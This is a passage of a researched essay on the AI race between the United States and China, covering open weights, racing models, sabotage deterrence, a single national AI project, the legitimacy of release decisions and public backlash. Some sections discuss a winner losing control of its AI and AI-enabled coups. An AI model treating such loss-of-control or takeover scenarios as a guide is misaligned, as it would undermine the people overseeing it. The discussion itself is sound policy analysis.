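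Open release may also bring more teams into the race, and with more teams the best two are usually closer in capability. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. The average chance of disaster is then about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If enmity among the five fell to 0.25, the chance would return to about 67%.

Knowing more about capability can also increase the danger. If the two teams in this example knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. When a developer publishes a model, everyone learns roughly how good the developer is, although it may have a better model in private.

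In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. He thought that in the longer term, openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the AI race so close that any team that delayed for safety would lose. He was more positive about openness on safety techniques and developers' goals. Publishing weights is closer to the first kind of openness because it passes on capability directly, but it also lets outside researchers work on safety.

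How an open release affects the American lead depends on who publishes it. When an American developer releases a model near the frontier, Chinese developers may catch up a little. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it gave its Chinese competitors and many others a better starting point, but Moonshot gained no capability from publishing its own weights. American companies could also study K3. Releasing the best American models would be most likely to shrink the American lead, but those models have so far stayed closed.

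People in an experiment behaved partly as the model would predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers concluded that competition, as well as a taste for risk, shaped these choices. The participants were playing a simple game, so governments might act differently. But the result suggests that dominance carries a risk the formula leaves out. In the formula, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a country that fell behind could also deploy a dangerous system.

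### Would a rival attack first?

A rival could sabotage the leader instead of cutting corners to catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed.

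If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, probably with cyberattacks first and then, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Each state would know this in advance and so wouldn't try. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and that they don't advocate attacks. They contrast it with earlier calls to seize a monopoly through superintelligence.

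Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman went further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that the assumption that makes racing attractive also makes it likely to provoke a war. A country has good reason to race only if winning would give it a decisive military advantage, because otherwise the prize isn't worth the danger. But if winning would give it that advantage and its rivals know it, they have good reason to attack before the race is over.

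A supporter of dominance can answer that rivals may not act on this logic. Rendall and colleagues, who are no friends of racing, give several reasons for doubt:

- Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists.
- An attack might not work. It is unclear whether hackers could stop a large AI programme.
- China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to start a war over activity in the other's data centres that looks harmless.

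These doubts also weaken the case for deterrence through sabotage, since a threat that rivals probably won't or can't carry out doesn't deter anyone. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because a large training run might be the start of a bid for dominance or the next version of a chatbot. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the arrangement becomes unstable if covert methods stop working. A government that could no longer slow its rival by hacking would have to choose between bombing data centres and accepting defeat.

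A country that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI might resort to bombing. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a dangerous shift in power. They think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

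The risk of a preventive attack seems small while neither government believes the other is about to win permanently. It would grow as that belief became more plausible, which is a serious problem for a strategy that openly aims at permanent superiority. Open weights could reduce the fear, because a country that can download a model a few months behind the best has less reason to think it is about to lose everything. But this would do little to reassure it if the leader had a much better model in private.

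### One national project

Some supporters of dominance want to combine the leading American laboratories into one project, as the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project implies. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, because merging teams reduces the number racing, which usually makes the winner more careful.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two of the researchers who studied AI-enabled coups, considered the proposal in their 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They were unsure how it would affect the race. American companies would stop competing with one another, but China might speed up if it took the merger as a sign that the race had become serious. They were also unsure whether a merger would improve security. A single project could concentrate its defences, but it would be a more attractive target and might provoke more determined attempts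 at theft.

Hadshar and Davidson found the effect on power clearer. Several companies now have models of similar ability, so no one company can keep such models from everyone else, and each can warn the public if another behaves badly. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so whoever controlled it would have exclusive access to the country's best AI. Mainly for this reason, they concluded that centralising was probably a bad idea.

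A single national project would therefore reduce the danger of a race but make a coup easier. Legislators could reduce the risk of a coup by dividing control of the project among several bodies and giving outside auditors access to its models. However, the people running the project would have much better AI than the auditors, and a government that felt it was in a race for survival would be under pressure to drop these checks. A joint project run by several democracies would be harder for one president to capture, but its members would take longer to agree on decisions.

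Having several companies is no guarantee either, since they might collude or a president might force them to cooperate. Still, a conspiracy that needs more people is easier to detect. The case for dominance rests partly on the claim that a democratic winner would still have elections and courts, so a national project that weakened them would remove one of the main reasons for wanting that country to win.

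### Is AI winner-take-all?

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that a decisive lead may be an illusion. He writes for the Asia Society, which promotes ties between Asia and the United States, and has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. Such companies would benefit from the narrower export controls he recommends.

Graylin says the gap between the best American and Chinese models was once 12 to 14 months and had narrowed to roughly two or three by the spring of 2026, even as the United States tightened its chip controls. Around the Lunar New Year, several Chinese companies released models that performed within a few per cent of the best American models at about a tenth of the price. The model that programmers used most in Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. A market whose leader changes that often is not winner-take-all,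 at least for models.

Other evidence mostly supports the view that followers are close behind. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, only slightly longer than Graylin's figure, although it compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. In hacking, Zhipu reportedly took about five months to come close to Mythos Preview, and K3 was well behind in July. So two or three months probably understates the lag in some of the abilities that armies care about most.

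Amodei credits distillation with bringing Chinese developers this close. Graylin finds this hard to believe, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. These figures show that Chinese developers could do original work, but not how much of a particular model was distilled from someone else's. Bessent thought less of China's hardware than Graylin does of its models, saying the country was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

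Even a real lead in models might have little military use. Graylin writes that approving a model for the most sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months, and planners reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations against Iran in 2026. A three-month lead would disappear long before the armed forces could use it. He also notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and the United States did not turn it into permanent control over the Soviet Union.

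Supporters of the winner-take-all view can accept nearly all of this, because they expect the future to be different. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, a small lead could become large before anyone else reaches the same point. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if developers keep scaling up. At that rate, about ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of ordinary progress and a four-month lead 40. Both are still shorter than the nuclear monopoly.

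This comparison may understate the leader's advantage. A country 30 months ahead in hacking might be able to slow its rival's research and so extend its lead, which the United States could not easily do to Soviet bomb-makers in the 1940s. Progress might also be much more than ten times as fast. But the leader would still have to turn its research into factories, weapons and trained people, which sceptics think will take much longer than the research itself. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal the leader's advances before they matter.

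To win permanently, the leading country would have to improve its AI faster than anyone could copy it, and then stop the copying. Researchers disagree about whether any country will improve that quickly. Rivals have so far matched one leading model after another within months, which suggests that copying is hard to stop. Until AI research runs mostly without people, a lead seems more likely to give a country temporary bargaining power than permanent dominance. That should reduce the fear of being second, and with it part of the reason to race.

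### Can the two countries hold back together?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. They reject this description, partly because it underrates the dangers of racing and partly because if one country races, the other becomes more likely to race too. Graylin instead compares the commercial contest to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or smaller game alone. The table ranks the outcomes for one country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), depending on which of these games it thinks it is in.

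| Outcome | As a prisoner's dilemma | As a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other country holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other country races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country always does better by racing (4 instead of 3 if the other country holds back, 2 instead of 1 if it races). In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and race otherwise. The games differ only in whether winning a race is better than having no race. Anyone who thinks a hasty winner could lose control of its AI or provoke a war has reason to choose the stag hunt as the model. Katzke and Futerman also describe the problem as one of trust.

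Graylin accepts that national security is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that governments play it repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's behaviour. This helps only to the extent that each can see what the other is doing, and a training run in a guarded data centre is hard to observe. Even so, communication helps more than almost anything else in the stag hunt, because the players already want the same outcome.

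American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their talks shortly before Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to Washington as candid and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due by November.

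On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its own November meeting or the presidents' summit in Shenzhen took its place.

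Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no AI should carry out "major military actions" on its own. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements from the talks include the agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua was vaguer, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

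TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, and that they have not agreed which actions count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is technically involved in the decision but may have no real chance to question it.

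The agreement also does not address the race itself. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit. Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

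A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons could reduce the risk of an accidental war. It would do little about the other dangers of a race unless the governments also agreed on how carefully to test their most powerful models. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is the closest they have come to such an agreement. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit would be their fourth meeting of the year.

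## Who has the right to decide whether powerful AI is released?

Trump and Xi discussed who should control AI in war, but they did not settle who may release a powerful model. The company that built the model has mostly made that decision. Moonshot published Kimi K3, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, is uneasy about this. He told an interviewer that there is "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading such companies, and that their power has concentrated "almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

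A company can make a good decision about a release without having the right to make it for everyone else, just as an elected parliament can use its rightful authority badly.

### Four tests of legitimacy

Philosophers don't agree on what makes a decision legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys many theories, and four of them supply useful tests:

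- Did the people whom the decision binds have an equal part in making it? Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, and that a fair democratic process makes its results legitimate.
- Could all of them accept the grounds for it? John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse.
- Are they free from arbitrary power? Philip Pettit holds that a legitimate state is one that its citizens control equally, because otherwise they live at the mercy of whoever does control it.
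- Does the decision serve them? Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

These philosophers were writing mainly about states, but the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the standard to any organisation that issues public directives, including international agencies and local councils. A few AI companies come close to this when they decide who may use the best models and for what. A company might reply that it governs nobody when it declines to sell a product, which is true of a bakery, whose customers can go elsewhere, but less true of a company whose decisions other people cannot avoid.

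### Should everyone affected have a say?

Christiano's test does not specify who should take part. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 for including everyone whose interests a decision might affect. He noticed that nobody can list these people in advance, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and even on which options they consider. He concluded that, in principle, almost everyone should have a vote on almost everything.

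Giving everyone in the world a say sounds absurd for most decisions, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic could put almost everyone at risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar case. Three parties are able to carry out a project, and two of them favour it, but it will affect millions of other people, nearly all of whom think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve the project, and it would exclude anyone who could have joined them but thought the project too dangerous to prepare for. In AI, that would exclude people who declined to build frontier models because they feared them.

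Eight billion people can't vote on each release, and they don't have equal stakes. A nurse whose hospital depends on old software has more to lose from a model that can hack than a farmer without an internet connection does, but the farmer may have more to gain from a free model that gives medical advice. It would be more practical to let representatives set general rules and to give people who expect harm a way to object.

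Wide participation wouldn't guarantee a good decision either. The philosopher Fabienne Peter asks what follows if an elected government fails to protect its people from climate change, and argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for citizens' will. Her example is relevant to AI because most voters know little about what a new model can do. Experts know more, but that doesn't give them a right to rule, and they disagree about the risks.

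### Four possible decision-makers

No likely decision-maker passes all four tests.

| Decision-maker | Equal part in the decision | Grounds all could accept | Freedom from arbitrary power | Service to those bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that keeps a model closed | None for outsiders | Possible if it explains itself | Weak, since it can change the terms | Plausible, because it knows the model |
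| Company that publishes weights | None for outsiders | Hard for people who bear only the risk | Better for users, no better for victims | Uncertain and hard to correct |
| National government that restricts access | Citizens only, if they can vote | Possible if it publishes its evidence | Depends on courts and elections | Depends on its expertise |
| International body | Indirect, through governments | Hard across political systems | Depends on vetoes and appeals | Could pool expertise, but slowly |

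Anthropic has shown how a closed developer can exercise arbitrary power. Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the company adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. On Pettit's view the reversal doesn't solve the problem, because users still depended on the company's willingness to listen. They also couldn't have contested a change they didn't know about. Konwinski, a computer scientist who wants public support for open research, accepts that many people at these companies are thoughtful, but argues that their good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

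A closed developer's strongest claim to decide rests on Raz's view that authority is legitimate when following it serves people better than their own judgement would. The developer may meet that standard because it has tested the model and can correct a mistake for every user at once. But Anthropic's policy also protected the company from competitors, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is restricting a model for safety or for profit.

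An elected government has a better claim to decide for its own citizens, because they can vote it out and a court may be able to strike down its orders. It has no such claim over foreigners. The American order of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from people in France and Japan who had no vote in American elections. A government can also fail Rawls's test at home if it keeps its evidence secret, because citizens then can't assess its reasons. A government that never tests models has little reason to think it judges them better than their developers do.

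An international body could represent far more of the people at risk, but it would be hard to design. If each country had one vote, a few thousand people in Tuvalu would count for as much as 1.4 billion in India. If votes followed population, India and China would hold more than a third of them. Many of the participating governments would not be democracies, so their delegates could not claim to speak for their people. Bostrom and colleagues also ask what should happen if four of five countries promise to respect a majority vote and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair to the others, but a decision made without it might have no effect.

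Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back risky work without a new institution. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following February, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. But their profession was fairly small, and they were not competing for billions of dollars in revenue.

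### Publishing is a unilateral act too

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes a decision for other people, even though it gives up control of the model by doing so. Users gain independence, but people who never use the model may have to live with what others do with it.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody may come under another's political power without consenting. Some philosophers count living in a country as tacit consent to its government. Neither idea of consent applies well to a model whose weights are published. Customers of a closed service at least accept its terms, but a patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using a downloaded model has agreed to nothing, and cannot move to a country where the model doesn't exist.

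All products put strangers at risk, as a supporter of open release can point out, and carmakers don't ask every pedestrian for consent. The law partly takes the place of that consent. Legislators set safety standards, drivers carry insurance, and manufacturers recall cars with bad brakes. Nobody can recall published weights, so if voters later elect a government that opposes the release, it can restrict future models but can't undo the release. Victims may also struggle to find out which model an attacker used, let alone claim compensation from its developer.

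Withholding a model is no more neutral than releasing it. It leaves users subject to the owner's will, and they didn't agree to that either. The main difference is that a company can reverse a decision to withhold a model by publishing it later. The delay may still have permanent effects. If the model would have helped doctors find a treatment, patients who die before its release won't benefit.

A developer has more to justify when it publishes a dangerous model than when it holds one back for a while. How much more depends on the risk the release adds. If five similar models are already public, a sixth adds little. But a developer that releases the first model able to guide an amateur through making a virus is making a decision that nobody else can reverse, on behalf of people it has not consulted.

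### The unilateralist's curse

Irreversible decisions become more dangerous when many people can make them separately. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several parties who all want what is best for everybody, and who could each take an action that affects everybody. Each party weighs the benefits and harms for itself, so some overestimate the action's value and others underestimate it. A harmful action will happen if just one party overestimates its value enough to go ahead.

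If each of *N* parties has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose ten developers have each built a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes.

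| Number of developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

This example assumes that no developer is reckless or greedy. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of error to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten would release the model would rise to 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case that resembles the dispute over open weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They argued that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Neither the governments nor the magazine asked the public whether the mechanism should be kept secret.

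Developers can weaken the curse by sharing their test results, so that one with a mistaken estimate has a chance to correct it. They can also demand stronger evidence before publishing, because a developer that is alone in thinking a release safe has probably made a mistake. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, a party should act only if it estimates the benefit to be above 0.54 when two parties could act, and above 1 when four could.

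Developers can instead defer to a majority vote. In the example above, at least six of the ten would have to make the same mistake for a vote to approve the harmful release. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is about 3 in a million.

Leaving the decision to national law doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse. If ten governments each decide whether to allow publication, the most permissive one can let a developer release a model, and people in the other nine countries can download it.

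### Objections to the curse

Real developers don't judge independently, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. In the extreme case, all ten would reach the same verdict, and the chance of a harmful release would be 5% instead of 40%. But a majority vote would then also be wrong 5% of the time, since all ten would vote for the same mistake. Shared judgement therefore weakens the curse but also makes voting a much less useful remedy. It would be better for developers to form their views separately and then decide together, or to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," as a reader's comment under the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* puts it.

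The curse can also block releases that people need. Suppose a model would do far more good than harm, but any of ten governments could veto it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is then about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop most decisions. Requiring everyone's agreement before publication would replace a bias toward releasing too much with a bias toward releasing too little. Majority voting avoids both biases if the voters' errors are reasonably independent.

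The essay objects that unilateral action has a good record, citing people such as Harriet Tubman, who helped others escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of deference would do more harm than good, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific danger. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War although most people with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the curse can exist even if it has sometimes helped to offset too much conformity.

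In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) considers what happens after the first decision. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Society can make good use of optimists when other people check their work. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where these checks are missing, including in rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he thought that future AI, though not the AI of the time, would fit all three categories.

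Once a model is published, no later trial can stop it. For a small model this hardly matters, because people can adapt to any limited harm it does. The argument for making developers decide together is therefore much stronger for the few most capable models than for open weights in general.

### Fair institutions or captured ones?

If developers shouldn't decide alone, some institution has to decide with them or for them. Opponents of regulation say this would concentrate power among officials and a few favoured companies. Amodei calls the choice between regulation and wide distribution of power a "false choice". He argues that fair institutions can decentralise power because they "vest power in ideas rather than people". An official who has to apply a published rule can't easily favour a friend, and a small company can appeal to the same rule against a large one. On Pettit's view, such rules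 make power less arbitrary, provided people can challenge both the rules and how officials apply them.

The usual reply is that companies capture their regulators, which come to serve the industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because a regulator needs technical information and experienced staff, and the largest AI companies have most of both. Those companies will also follow every detail of a proposed rule that could cost them billions, while the public barely notices it. In 2024 Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published an essay warning that licences for AI developers might concentrate development among the major players. It also raised the concern that parts of some governments treated those companies as the only ones they needed to consult. The essay argues for open-source AI as a way to decentralise power.

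The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a reason to limit its powers, but it doesn't show that companies should decide alone. Without a regulator, a developer already gets its way, which is roughly what it would hope to achieve by capturing one. A captured regulator is worse than none if it can also keep competitors out. So the power to license every developer is riskier than the power to test a few very capable models.

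Amodei favours exemptions for smaller companies. These would protect most start-ups, but a successful one would eventually lose its exemption and have to follow rules that its largest competitors had helped to shape.

Amodei also supports an idea from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA. FINRA regulates American brokerage firms, which fund it, and answers to a government commission. An AI version could hire people who understand the technology, which would help it pass Raz's test, but its dependence on the industry would also make it prone to capture by the industry. Whether it decentralised power would depend partly on who appointed its leaders, whether it published the reasons for its decisions, and whether an open-weight developer or a member of the public could appeal.

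### Meta's board as a test case

Mark Zuckerberg plans to have Meta's board approve safety criteria and review releases, intended as an internal check. In Meta's August 2026 essay, he writes that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed, and he would like the industry to adopt a similar arrangement.

The plan could help if executives wanted to rush out a model to match a competitor, because they would have to justify the release to people outside the development team. But Zuckerberg doesn't say what happens if the board finds that a release fails the criteria. He is both chairman and chief executive, according to Meta's *leadership and governance* page. He also controls the company, so directors who resisted him could lose their seats.

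The directors' purpose is another problem. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), which predate the plan, direct the board towards "enhancing long-term value for Meta shareholders". Directors with this aim would have good reason to prevent a disaster that led to huge lawsuits, but less reason to prevent harm that nobody could trace to Meta. If strangers have modified an open-weight model, the harm it causes is quite likely to be untraceable.

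*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) set a more demanding standard a month before Zuckerberg announced his plan. Yoshino and Lemos belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to rule on what may appear on its social media platforms, so they have an interest in recommending its example. They want overseers to be independent of the company, come from many parts of the world, and make binding decisions that they publish. They also want the standards to come from outside the company or be ones that it can't change for convenience. Meta's directors may be independent in the sense that most don't work for the company, but they don't represent the people at risk. Zuckerberg does not promise in his essay to publish the criteria or the reviews.

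Meta has let its Oversight Board overrule it on particular posts while its chief executive kept control of broader policy, which suggests how far the company will bind itself. The board makes binding decisions on content, and Meta has committed money to keep it running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*. In January 2025, however, Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration. Three months later, the board criticised these changes as hasty. A review of open weights would also have to come before publication to be useful, whereas a mistaken decision about a post is easy to correct.

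Outside checks on Meta were weak when Zuckerberg wrote his essay. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for voluntary review. Yeniçağ's *ABD'den Meta'ya yapay zeka baskısı iddiası*, relaying unnamed sources from *The New York Times*, described Meta as the only large American developer that had not agreed. Companies can decline a voluntary review, so such a programme gives officials little power to abuse, but they also can't do much to stop a release.

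In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety tests and was asking independent experts and critics to review its work, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He still held that each laboratory was responsible for its own pace. The delay suggests that Meta will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but Zuckerberg presented it as the company's own choice, so we can infer little from it about the board's independence.

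Meta could consult some of the people affected without giving up the plan. Its *Governance Innovation* page describes Community Forums, organised public discussions that the company began to pilot in 2022. A forum with members from many countries could debate the safety criteria before the directors approved them, and Meta could publish its response to each recommendation, though the recommendations would still be advisory. A better test of the plan will come if Zuckerberg wants to release a model and the directors refuse.

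## Does a winner-take-all race cause a political backlash at home?

Critics of the race for AI dominance expect people in the racing countries to resist decisions about AI, even when a company or government has the right to make them. American voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI data centres helped shape several important contests. It is less clear that the race caused this anger, because electricity bills, fear for jobs and an older dislike of technology companies could each explain part of it.

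The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Leaders describe AI as a race that their country has to win.
2. They set aside costs and objections, because dealing with them would slow the country down.
3. People come to believe that a few companies and investors get the gains while everyone else pays.
4. They withdraw their consent through protests, local vetoes on construction, votes and demands for regulation.

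Speeches and lobbying papers can establish the first step. The second requires evidence that officials would have made different decisions if nobody had mentioned the race. Surveys can test the third. The fourth is the hardest to establish because people might object to AI however their leaders pursued it, so the critics need evidence that people would object less if their leaders had not treated it as a race.

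### How the race became a reason for everything

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when Beijing announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used these fears. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators questioning him after a privacy scandal that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

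The military suppliers Palantir and Scale AI made a similar case, urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in the same period. By 2025 OpenAI was citing the race with China to ask for faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. Its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

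The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the use of the argument has changed. Companies first used it mostly to resist rules, including a federal privacy law and a set of antitrust bills in 2022. More recently, it has also been used to support subsidies, direct investment and export controls. The institute warns that the leading companies could come to seem too strategically important to fail.

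People have used the race to argue for opposite export policies. Anthropic cites it in favour of tighter chip controls, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. An official who believes in the race still has to choose between these policies.

Politicians of both parties describe AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

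All this is good evidence for the first step. The evidence for the second is weaker, because companies lobby with many arguments at once. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said California's SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." The governor vetoed the bill, but that doesn't show China was the reason. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". President Trump's resistance to slowing AI down is a clearer case, since he has cited competition from China as his reason.

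Some researchers think the race is largely an American invention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. According to Transformer, China's main plan for using AI never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, although the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

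Transformer has connections too, since its article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the newsletter's main funder concentrates on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. The article also concedes that some people who warn about China are sincere. Voters can resent the burdens of a race whether or not it is real, so the backlash argument doesn't depend much on who is right about China. Whether leaders were justified in imposing those burdens does depend a good deal on who is right.

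### What Americans want when China is in the question

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A few months later, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said the same.

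Answers to poll questions about China depend on what alternative the pollsters offer. People had to choose between speed and caution in polls by the AI Policy Institute (TIME, *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*), Fox News (*Voters say go slow on AI development*) and Change Research (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). They could say they wanted both in polls by Pew Research Center (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026), CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026) and AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

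| Source | Date and sample | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
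| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How much it matters that the United States leads the world in AI development | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| CBS News | September 2026, 2,051 adults | Competition with China, and the pace of AI | Most said the US must develop AI faster than China, but people also wanted to slow down |
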